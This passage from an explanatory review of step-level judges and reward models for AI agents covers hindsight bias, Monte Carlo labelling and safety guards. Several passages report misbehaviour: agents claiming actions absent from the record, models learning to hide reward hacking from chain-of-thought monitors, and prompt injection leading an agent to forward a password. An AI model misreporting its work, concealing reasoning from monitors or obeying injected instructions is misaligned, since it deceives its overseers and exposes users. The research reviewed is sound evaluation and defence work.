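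Two people labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Both could consult official solutions and the labels of three language models, which may have made their answers more alike. To check this, Fan and colleagues had other annotators label 100 of the attempts without the models' suggestions, and these labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier, but the lower agreement would also be consistent with a modest bias from them. People disagreed on at least one step in ten in both comparisons, so a judge can't be expected to match a single set of labels perfectly.

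The judges read the whole attempt before labelling its steps. The best of the 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. The best open model, a version of Qwen3-30B, reached 68.5%. A judge that called every step correct would score about 63%, based on the published label shares. Eight of the judges scored below that, at 60% or less.

Finding the first error is harder. The best judge got it right in 65.8% of attempts, counting those where it correctly found no error. Training methods that derive their labels from the first error, such as *SEAgent*, depend on this judgement. If the judge places the error a few steps too early or too late, every step in between gets the wrong label.

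The strongest judges also approve too many steps, and have the most trouble with neutral ones, which they often label as helpful. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of a neutral step often depends on what happens later, such as whether the agent uses a document it found. These judges could see the later steps but still drew the wrong conclusion, as happened with the repeated "inventory" commands in the cooking game.

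Labels of this quality can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, in thinking mode, choose one of eight finished attempts at each research question. It chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it took the first attempt it thought successful, and 64.2% of the time when it used step labels to choose among all the attempts it thought successful. With Gemini the gain was only about two points. The percentages imply a test of 53 questions, so the gain was four questions for DeepSeek and one for Gemini.

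### Judges without the later steps

Each judge in *Counsel* checks a step for errors using the action and what the agent had seen when it acted, but nothing that came later. The human reviewers see the whole attempt, including what came later, and decide whether each reported error is real and whether the judge explained it correctly.

| Judge | Errors reported | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
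|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

*Counsel* puts its strongest judge at about 88% for the right step and 65% for the right reason, slightly above these pooled figures. By either set of figures, a judge that never sees the consequences can be right about most of the errors it reports. More reasoning also cut GPT-OSS-120B's share of false alarms from 41% to 16% with the same evidence, so a judge can improve considerably without seeing more of the record.

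These figures can't be compared with the 81.6% from Fan and colleagues, because the reviewers looked only at errors that a judge had reported. A judge that reports one obvious error and misses ten would score 100%. Qwen3-235B had the fewest false alarms, but it found only 216 real errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning. Hindsight may also lead the reviewers to mark a judge wrong for reporting a step that looked like an error at the time but turned out to be harmless.

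### Both views on the same steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges against the same labels with and without showing them the later steps. It labels 346 key steps from attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks, including 182 good steps that raised the chance of success and weren't obvious choices, and 164 bad steps that lowered it but looked reasonable. The annotators mostly left out redundant steps, which they found hard to identify reliably, and deliberately included good steps from failed attempts and bad steps from successful ones.

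One prompt gave the judge the record up to the step being labelled, and another gave it the whole attempt. The table gives the share of all steps that each judge labelled correctly and the share of bad steps that it caught.

| Judge | Correct, up to the step | Correct, whole attempt | Bad steps caught, up to the step | Bad steps caught, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 52.0 | 55.8 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
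| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 61.7 | 64.0 | 41.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 60.1 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 33.5 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 67.9 | 66.9 | 44.5 | 67.7 |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 63.3 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 26.2 |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 61.6 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 26.8 |

Seeing the whole attempt made no difference to the judges' average accuracy, which was about 61% with or without it. Three judges improved and three got worse. The best judge, GLM-4.5V-106B, became much stricter. It caught 68% of the bad steps, up from 45%, but approved only 66% of the good ones, down from 89%.

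*CUARewardBench* attributes this strictness to the later steps, which reveal that some actions were mistakes even though they looked reasonable when the agent took them. That may be true of GLM and Qwen2.5VL-32B, but the two GUI-OWL models caught only about half as many bad steps after seeing the whole attempt. Unlike the other prompt, the one with the whole attempt also asks the judge to assess overall success, find redundant steps and suggest better actions. Any of these requests could have changed the judge's standards, so the test is weak evidence about hindsight. It does show that a longer record doesn't reliably improve a judge, at least among these open models from 2025.

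The whole attempt and the shorter record may be more useful together. When GLM and Qwen2.5VL-32B both read the whole attempt and gave a verdict only if they agreed, they answered for about 68% of the steps and were right on 73% of those. Also requiring GLM's verdict from the shorter record to agree raised the accuracy to 83% but left more than half of the steps without a verdict.

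## How can the outcome or the record mislead the judge?

A judge that knows how an attempt ended can misuse that knowledge in two ways. Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable the result was.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Their participants read about medical decisions and money gambles along with the results, and rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when it had turned out well, even though they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). In three experiments, people who learned how an event had ended saw that ending as relatively inevitable. AHRQ PSNet, a US website on patient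 safety, applies this finding to people who investigate medical errors, whose task is much like that of a judge looking for the first error in a failed attempt.

### A lucky choice

Take again the agent that reaches the side table with a cold mug. It succeeds 40% of the time overall, 80% of the time after setting off for the microwave, and 20% of the time after putting the mug down. In one attempt it puts the mug down, happens to touch it again, notices that it is cold and finishes the task. The gamble had a 20% chance of success and paid off. The action's label now depends on what the judge rates:

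| What the judge rates | Value | Label (value minus 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| The choice, with hindsight bias | 0.60, for example | +0.20 |
| The result | 1 | +0.60 |

Bad luck can make a good choice score badly. If the agent goes to the microwave and the attempt fails, a judge that rates the result gives −0.40, while one that rates the choice gives +0.40.

Luck averages out over many attempts. Of 60 attempts in which the agent puts down the cold mug, about 12 earn +0.60 and 48 earn −0.40. The average is −0.20, which is the correct advantage, so training on results can work if the failures stay in the data. If the agent only imitates successful attempts, 12 of every 40 attempts it copies include putting down a cold mug.

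A judge can be right to raise its estimate of an action's chance of success after seeing the action succeed. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that when the probability was uncertain beforehand, the result is evidence about it. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to a 20% and a 60% chance that putting the mug down will succeed, so its estimate is 40%. A success is three times as likely under the higher figure, so seeing one should raise the estimate to 50%. If the chance is already known to be 20%, a success should not change the estimate, so a clean test of hindsight bias needs known odds.

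### Lessons from a single failure

Some agents write a short lesson after each attempt and read it before the next one. A single piece of luck can then affect later decisions, with no other attempts to average it out. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether this happens when the odds are recorded. The experiment concerns written lessons, not step labels, but both require a model to judge a finished attempt.

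The 256 test tasks were routine jobs, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and each offered two tools that differed only in reliability. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for agent memory. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

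One more failure should hardly affect the choice between the two tools. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs. Another failure lowers its success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the worse tool's 60.4%. The table shows how often, on average, 11 models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| What the model read besides the log and the failure | Chose the worse tool |
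|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure, standard instructions | 11.6% |
| The same, with a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| The same, with neutral instructions that allow "change nothing" | 3.1% |

The lesson gave the model no new observations, yet it made some models abandon the better tool. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.4% with the lesson, 0.3% with the irrelevant fact). The difference may arise because ReasoningBank has separate instructions for failures, which call for an explanation of why the attempt failed and how to prevent it, and so presuppose that the agent did something wrong.

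Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson from the failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was larger when the log lacked a statement that failures were independent (18.1 percentage points, against 4.2 with it). Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly an error.

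The two changes to the instructions reduced the effect on average, but neither reduced it much for Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested them only with uninformative failures. A model that discounts a single failure might also keep using a tool that really is broken.

Nakayashiki cites two other studies that suggest hindsight affects language models' judgments. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning*, found that models' clinical judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. Such a shift is not necessarily a bias, since later symptoms can be evidence about an earlier condition.

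### Hiding the ending or rewarding the method

The surest way to keep the ending from influencing a label is to leave it out of the judge's prompt, as *Counsel* does. Telling the judge to ignore it may not be enough. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked language models to reason as of a given date and found that their answers often drew on later events, even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff. The models knew those events from training, so the result is only indirect evidence about a judge that has the later steps in its prompt. Withholding the later steps can also make labels worse, since including them improved the training labels in ALFWorld and WebShop.

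A judge can instead keep the whole record and reward the way the agent worked. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that repair software, using test results together with a rubric that scores how well the agent checks its work and responds to the evidence it finds. Suppose one agent reproduces a bug, sees its first fix fail and revises it, while another guesses a fix and submits it unchecked. Such a rubric should favour the first agent even if the guess passes the tests.

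An agent trained with this rubric repaired 69.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and 73.0% when a second model chose among several attempts. Both figures also reflect the rest of the training, so they don't show how much the rubric contributed. Peng and colleagues also estimate how promising a failed attempt looked at each point and train the agent to imitate the stretches where that estimate rose, so the agent can still learn from the good work in a failed attempt.

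### Comparing the agent's prediction with the result

The agent's own expectations offer another way to tell skill from luck. In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent's model predicts whether an action will succeed before it sees any feedback. It answers several times, and the majority counts. Comparing the prediction with the result gives four cases:

| | The action succeeds | The action fails |
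|---|---|---|
| **Predicted success** | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
| **Predicted failure** | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

Ordinary outcome training doesn't distinguish expected successes or failures from surprising ones. Prospective Hindsight multiplies the training loss for each attempt by 1 + αξ, where ξ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With the default α of 1, a surprising result counts twice as much as an expected one. The method treats "uncertain" predictions separately.

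This method only partly separates skill from luck. An underconfident success may be a lucky gamble or a sound choice that the agent wrongly doubted, and the method increases the credit for both. Suppose the agent at the side table correctly expects to fail after putting the mug down. Its occasional successes then count +1.20 instead of +0.60, while its failures still count −0.40. The average is 0.2 × 1.20 − 0.8 × 0.40 = −0.08, a much weaker penalty than the correct −0.20. Checking its hand, which succeeds 40% of the time and should get zero, gets 0.4 × 1.20 − 0.6 × 0.40 = +0.24. Going to the microwave gets +0.32 instead of +0.40, so the useless check scores almost as well.

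Chance in the result causes the distortion. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that the uncertainty about a result has two parts, pure chance and a part that later information could explain. Either can cause a wrong prediction. When a question has a fixed right answer, the result doesn't depend on chance, so a surprise points to something the agent misjudged.

The published tests on science questions and single-turn tool use are closer to that simpler case. The tests combine the method with SDPO, an existing training method, and include a control that apparently gives the extra weight at random. In the table, "Overconfident" is the share of predicted successes that failed, measured near the end of training.

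| Training | Science: accuracy | Science: overconfident | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 63.0 | 34.2 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| Extra weight at random | 65.4 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 36.3 |
| Prospective Hindsight, α = 1 | 64.0 | 23.9 | 58.2 | 33.6 |

The method made the agents better at predicting their own failures, especially on the science questions. It didn't make them more accurate than random weighting did, and with other values of α their accuracy on the science questions was at most 0.4 points above the control's.

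### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

A judge can also err when its evidence is incomplete. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund without checking whether the order is eligible. If the order happens to be eligible, the customer gets the same reply as if the agent had checked, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell that the agent skipped the check.

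In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how often judges catch faults that the agent's reply doesn't reveal, using a simulated support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program made faulty copies by changing one step in each. Judges then rated 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on their type.

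The judge flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because their text was the same as in the faulty runs. Those figures therefore don't show that it detected some of the faults. Mohammadi recommends taking the share of faulty copies that a judge flags and subtracting the share of clean originals it flags, which gives zero for the hidden faults.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between the share of faulty runs it flagged and the share of clean runs it flagged fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. As in the experiments with JEV, the judge needed to be asked the right question as well as shown the evidence.

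Even when the judge could see every step, it rarely checked whether the agent's reply was true. In some runs the agent claimed to have done something that appears nowhere in the record, such as cancelling a subscription. The judge flagged one of these four invented claims all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

The perfect result on hidden faults probably overstates how well the judge would do in practice. The test included only 100 clean runs, so the judge's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of its alarms could be false. Natural faults were also harder to catch than inserted ones. A judge that checked every step flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that the program inserted. When a language model acted as the agent, 13 of 60 runs ended too early, and the same judge flagged only six of them.

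### When steps are missing from the record

A record that appears complete may leave out steps. A system may show several operations as one, report only the result of work it passed to a second agent, or shorten the early history to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested all three on existing trajectories. Seven language models judged the same trajectory in full, with some steps hidden, and with those steps restored. The table shows how many verdicts that were correct on the full record became wrong or disappeared when steps were hidden.

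| How the steps were hidden | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several operations shown as one | 31.0% |
| Work by a second agent, with only its result shown | 30.9% |
| Earlier history replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

Restoring the missing steps corrected 85.5% of the verdicts that had become wrong without them, but it also made 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct wrong. The loss rates somewhat overstate the damage because they leave out wrong verdicts that became right when steps were missing. Some of the initially correct verdicts may also have been lucky guesses.

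When they failed, judges that gave a direct verdict mostly got it wrong, while those that first had to identify supporting evidence often declined to answer. When several operations appeared as one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judging single steps from AgentProcessBench, lost 18.3% of its correct verdicts with the direct method and 33.2% with the evidence-based method. The evidence-based method may still be better for training, where a missing label usually does less harm than a wrong one.

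The simplest remedy is to keep the original steps and let the judge look them up. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a judge called Sauron searches both the record and the final state of the environment. It must cite a source for each claim it makes, and a separate check compares the claim with that source. In one example, a judge that trusted the agent's saved report would miss an error, because the report gives a total of $1,147 spent at Amazon while the account data the agent had retrieved shows $1,832.48.

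Sauron, a judge that can read the full record, caught 97% of inserted faults and flagged 2% of the matching clean runs. It did better than other judges that could read the full record, so how a judge checks evidence also matters. Sauron can't check anything missing from both the record and the environment. If it runs out of time, it counts a requirement as unmet, so an agent could lose marks because the record is incomplete.

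### A false note can override good evidence

Good evidence doesn't help if the judge disregards it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished. Each judge rated an attempt three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then rated the attempt three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite conclusion.

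The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a new database. With and without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the note lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70, turning a pass into a fail. The two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert in 67% and 75% of the verdicts that the note overturned.

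A note stating that there was an error influenced the judge far more than a request to check for one. A confident claim had more effect than a hedged one, and a domain expert's opinion had more effect than another language model's. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success.

When a cheap model screens attempts before a better one judges them, the second judge should not see the first verdict, or should see it only as a question to investigate. Warnings and similar simple measures reduced the harm but also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes. Brown and colleagues did not test step labels, but telling a judge that an attempt failed, even when this is true, could similarly lead it to find fault with sound steps.

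### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can show why it took an action. For example, putting down a cold mug makes sense if the agent needs a free hand for the microwave door, but a judge that sees only the action may take it for a common mistake. Mohammadi cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors that read the reasoning detected misbehaviour far better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

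An agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it really decided, and training can make that account less reliable. Sanayei and colleagues point out that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide evidence of reward hacking, which means earning reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Reasoning that is useful to a judge that only watches the agent can therefore be risky for a judge that sets its rewards.

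OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought to its automated graders during reinforcement learning. Its monitors do read the chain of thought, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company is expanding this monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that caused it.

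The separation has failed in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, where graders had access to the reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this access made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

A grader that can't read the agent's reasoning has to infer the purpose of an action from the record. Later steps can help. If the agent puts a mug down, opens the microwave and picks the mug up again, it probably put the mug down to free its hand.

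## Can labels made afterwards train a judge that must decide beforehand?

Some actions may be impossible to undo, such as making a payment, sending an email, or deleting a folder that had no backup. Dantas and colleagues add recommending the wrong medication and misconfiguring a software deployment. A judge has to rule on these actions before they run, using only the steps so far and the proposed action. But it can first learn how similar actions turned out by training on thousands of finished attempts, including evidence from later steps.

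### Turning finished runs into a forecast

The most direct way to do this is Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates a probability by repeated trial. Suppose the agent at the side table sets off for the microwave with its cold mug. A program restores the kitchen to the moment just after that action, lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this ten times. If seven of the runs end with a hot mug on the table, the action's label is 0.7, which is an estimate of its Q value.

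A scorer then trains on many such examples. Its input is the prefix and the action, and its target is the label. For a label y and a prediction q, a common choice of loss is:

loss = −[y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)]

Over many examples of the same situation, this loss is smallest when q equals the average label. The trained scorer can therefore estimate a new proposal's chance of success without any further runs. Its training labels depend on what happened after each action, but it doesn't need that information as input.

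Like Q, the label depends on the policy that finished the runs. A sensible action can get a low label because a weak agent failed later in the run. Mistakes get high labels when a strong agent recovers from them.

The fewer the runs, the more chance affects the label. With a true success rate of 0.7 and ten runs, the label's standard error is about 0.14. If a second action has a true rate of 0.6 and also gets ten runs, it gets the higher label about 24% of the time. A scorer can average out some of this noise when similar situations recur. More runs also reduce the noise but take more computation, and ten runs for every step of a 30-step attempt already add up to 300.

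Those runs also require an environment that a program can restore to an earlier state, and making ten real payments to label one would be impractical. Labels for irreversible actions usually have to come from a simulator or a test account, so the accuracy of the scorer's forecasts is limited by how closely that setup matches the real system.

### Two methods named AgentPRM

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) introduced AgentPRM, which labels actions without restoring the environment in the middle of a task. The agent makes 10,000 attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks, with several attempts at each task. A program finds the attempts that took the same action after the same history and labels that action with the average of their final rewards, counting a later success slightly less than an earlier one.

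The scorer learns to predict these labels and then helps train the agent. Given a recorded situation, the agent proposes new responses, the scorer ranks them, and training makes the one ranked higher more likely. As in PRO-CUA, the agent carries out none of these responses. The improved agent then makes 10,000 new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The method needs fewer resets but gets less evidence for each label. Because a situation includes the whole history, two attempts that differ at an early step never share a situation again. Choudhury notes that few situations recur, so many labels must rest on a single run. The scorer has to learn the pattern from similar histories.

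The agent and the scorer were both based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The table shows the percentage of 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks that the agent finished on its own and when a scorer chose among 16 proposals at each step.

| Training so far | Agent alone | Best of 16 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| One round | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Two rounds | 85.8 | 88.8 |
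| Three rounds | 88.1 | 91.0 |

A scorer that sees only the prefix can evidently help train an agent. The experiment doesn't show whether it works better than outcome rewards, because Choudhury did not train an agent on outcomes alone with the same attempts. A variant, InversePRM, uses no outcomes. Its scorer learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent reached 86.6% after two rounds, but this required 10,000 expert demonstrations.

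Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, gave the same name to a different method. Their scorer learns two quantities, which they call promise and progress:

- promise = Q(s_t, a_t)
- progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Promise is the Q value, and progress is its change since the previous action. In the mug example, setting off for the microwave has a promise of 0.80 and a progress of +0.40. In an environment without chance events, the value after one action is also the value before the next, so progress equals the advantage, Q − V.

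The training loss adds the squared error in progress to the squared error in promise. The progress term pushes the scorer to get the differences between neighbouring steps right. It would add nothing if every promise were exactly right, but real scorers make errors. A scorer that rates every step 0.1 too high has no error in progress, while one that is 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next has a progress error of 0.2. Performance dropped when Xi and colleagues removed the term.

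They also replaced the repeated runs with temporal-difference learning, which uses the scorer's own estimates to set its training targets. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each task. The target for a step is the scorer's current estimate plus the changes in its estimates at later steps, with more distant changes given less weight. The target for the last step is the real result, and repeated passes spread information about that result to earlier steps. This method needs no resets, but errors in the scorer's early estimates can carry over into its targets.

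Xi and colleagues tested the scorer with a Qwen2.5-3B agent and a beam search, which keeps the eight best branches of a task and tries eight actions from each. They compared the scorer with an outcome scorer and with a step scorer that copies each attempt's result to all of its steps. The figures are success rates for WebShop and TextCraft, a crafting game, and average rewards for BabyAI, a grid world.

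| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Copies the result to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains in WebShop and TextCraft are large, though each test had only about 100 tasks. A search like this also runs several versions of the task, so it can't be used where each branch would place a real order. The result is therefore better evidence for the scorer than for using it in a search.

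Temporal-difference labels also beat Monte Carlo labels, by 76.0% to 70.5% in WebShop, where the Monte Carlo method sampled 1.9 times as much text. But the Monte Carlo method in this comparison labelled an action 1 if any of 16 runs succeeded and 0 otherwise, instead of averaging the results. An action that leads to success 20% of the time gets a 1 in 97% of cases under this rule, and one that leads to success 5% of the time gets a 1 in more than half. Putting down the cold mug would therefore nearly always get the same label as going to the microwave. Averaging the 16 results would have kept the difference between them without any extra sampling, so the comparison provides little evidence about Monte Carlo labelling as described above.

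### When the agent outgrows its scorer

A scorer fitted to one policy can become inaccurate when training changes that policy. Suppose the old agent rarely managed to open the microwave, so the scorer learned to give going to the microwave a 0.2 chance of success. If the new agent opens the door every time, the real chance may be 0.8, but the scorer's low score still steers the agent away. The new agent may also try actions that rarely appeared in the old attempts, so the scorer had few examples of them to learn from.

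Choudhury deals with this by retraining the scorer on fresh attempts in each round and penalising the agent for moving far from the policy that produced them. In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the average reward the scorer gave kept rising. Choudhury suggests that the agent's drift or too few training runs for the scorer may have caused this.

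A slightly outdated scorer can still be useful. In the table of Choudhury's results, the scorer that chose among the agent's proposals after one round had learned only from attempts made before that round. It raised the newer agent's success by about ten points, compared with a three-point gain when it was used with the older agent it was fitted to. A scorer may remain good enough to choose among an agent's natural proposals after it has stopped being a safe target for training.

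*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates step rewards afresh from each group of attempts instead of using a stored scorer. It treats situations that match in the relevant details as the same point on a map, and draws an arrow for each action that led from one point to another. Each point gets a value of γ^d, where d is the smallest number of recorded steps from there to a success and γ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. An action's reward is the change in value it produced.

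Suppose the agent with the cold mug is five steps from success, which gives a value of 0.59. Going to the microwave leaves four steps and a value of 0.66, so that action scores about +0.07. Putting the mug down leaves six steps and a value of 0.53, so that action scores about −0.06. An agent that goes to the microwave and later fails still gets the +0.07 if another attempt in the group succeeded from the same point.

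These rewards can't become outdated because they come from the current agent's attempts. They can be too high, though, because the map records only that a route once led to success, not how often. They can't help a judge rate an action that wasn't tried in any of the group's attempts, and a group in which every attempt fails provides no signal.

In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with RewardFlow finished 62.8% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. Feng and colleagues also tried adding step rewards from fixed scorers. This did not help, as the agent finished only 48.4% of tasks with the best of them, Selene-8B. The 1.6-point difference from GRPO alone is smaller than the spread of about three points between GRPO's training runs. Feng and colleagues discuss scorers that fail to carry over when the policy changes, but this comparison doesn't show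 whether Selene-8B didn't help for that reason or because it fitted the task poorly from the start.

### What a judge without the future cannot know

Even a perfectly up-to-date scorer has less to go on than a judge who has read the whole record. Yao and colleagues, whose method MISE trains an agent on its own hindsight ratings, derived a formula that shows the size of this gap. They imagine a hindsight policy π_P, which starts from a reference policy and makes an action more likely the better the judge rates it after seeing the future. They compare it with the agent's policy π, which sees only the past:

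D[π_P(a | past, future) ‖ π(a | past)] = I(a; future | past) + D[π_P(a | past) ‖ π(a | past)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the future reduces uncertainty about the action the hindsight policy would choose. The last term measures how far the agent is from the hindsight policy's average choice over all possible futures.

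Suppose the agent can heat the mug in a microwave, which works 70% of the time, or on a stove. The hindsight policy picks the microwave 90% of the time when the later record shows it working and 10% of the time when the record shows it broken, which averages to 66%. An agent that doesn't know whether the microwave works comes closest to the hindsight policy by also picking it 66% of the time. The last term is then zero, leaving only the mutual information of 0.46 bits. If the agent picks the microwave half of the time instead, the last term adds 0.08 bits.

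Yao and colleagues interpret the first term as something training reduces, so that the agent learns to choose as well as if it had seen the future. But as written, the term depends only on the hindsight policy and the futures, so changing the agent's choice can't reduce it while those stay the same. The agent can reduce it by gathering information. If it first checks whether the microwave works, that fact becomes part of the past, and the later record adds less new information.

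The last term causes a different problem. It pulls the agent towards the judge's average preferences even when the judge is biased, and Yao and colleagues give this as their reason for correcting the judge's ratings. The formula is also only a guide to what reward training does, because it measures the divergence from the hindsight policy to the agent, while their proof linking divergence to reward uses the opposite direction. The two directions generally give different values.

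A scorer trained on hindsight labels sees only the prefix, as the agent does, so it can learn the average label for that prefix but not which future will occur. If the microwave works 70% of the time and nothing in the prefix shows whether it works today, the right forecast is the average of the labels for the two cases, weighted 70/30.

### Teaching the agent to foresee its own mistakes

An agent can also learn foresight without a separate judge. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent's model predicts what knowledge a task will require or what is likely to go wrong, and the agent then attempts the task. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the same model receives the finished attempt, the correct answer and sometimes a note about the error.

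The copy reads the agent's original prediction and, at each word, gives the probabilities it now assigns to the next one. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards these, so the copy doesn't have to write a new prediction for the agent to imitate. For the cold mug, the copy might put more weight on "the mug must be hot before it goes on the table" after reading an attempt that failed for that reason. The training is meant to change how the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to write out such warnings when it is deployed.

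Zhang and colleagues added this training to GRPO with a small weight, using only the predictions about what could go wrong. A 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 67.8% to 71.0% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and from 77.2% to 83.1% on WebShop. A 9-billion-parameter agent gained 1.1 points on the ALFWorld tasks and 6.1 points on WebShop. But when the researchers combined it with a different training method, the larger agent's WebShop result fell by 3.6 points.

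The gain was largest with a 2-billion-parameter model, where 98% of the groups contained only failures and so gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Ordinary training ended with a success rate of 0%, and adding the predictions raised it to 60.6% with the same number of attempts. Some of this advantage may come from the correct answer, which the frozen copy reads but GRPO uses only to check results. The method makes its prediction once, before the task begins, so it can't replace a check on a particular payment or deletion.

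### Screening actions for safety

A safety judge, usually called a guard, must decide before an action runs whether it could cause harm. One common danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. For example, the guard may see that an agent asked to summarise an inbox is about to forward a password.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one guard to check both finished trajectories and proposed actions. Real examples of harm are rare, so they generated synthetic ones. A planner designs a task and chooses in advance which action will be the first unsafe one, and a simulator plays the task out. The system then returns to the moment before that action and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way.

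The safe and unsafe versions share the same task and earlier steps, so the guard can tell them apart only by the action. Another harmless task uses the same tools, which keeps the guard from treating a tool as dangerous in itself. Labelling doesn't require guessing where the trouble began, because the planner put it there.

The final guard has 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was 83.0% on three sets of finished trajectories and 84.8% on two sets of proposed actions, compared with 83.0% and 81.3% for GPT-5.4. The two settings use different cases, so these averages don't show that judging beforehand is as easy as judging afterwards. Results vary widely within each setting. On proposed actions, the guard scored 95.7% on one set and 73.8% on the other.

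*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Guard, which checks only proposed tool calls. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. The table compares TS-Guard with GPT-4o on calls from three collections, counting controversial calls as unsafe. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, recall and numbers of calls.

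| Source of the calls | Guard | Accuracy | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | TS-Guard | 84.8% | 97% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 96% | 78% |
| ASB | TS-Guard | 95.0% | 94% | 4% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 65.8% | 60% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | TS-Guard | 91.7% | 89% | 7% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 55.7% | 100% | 62% |

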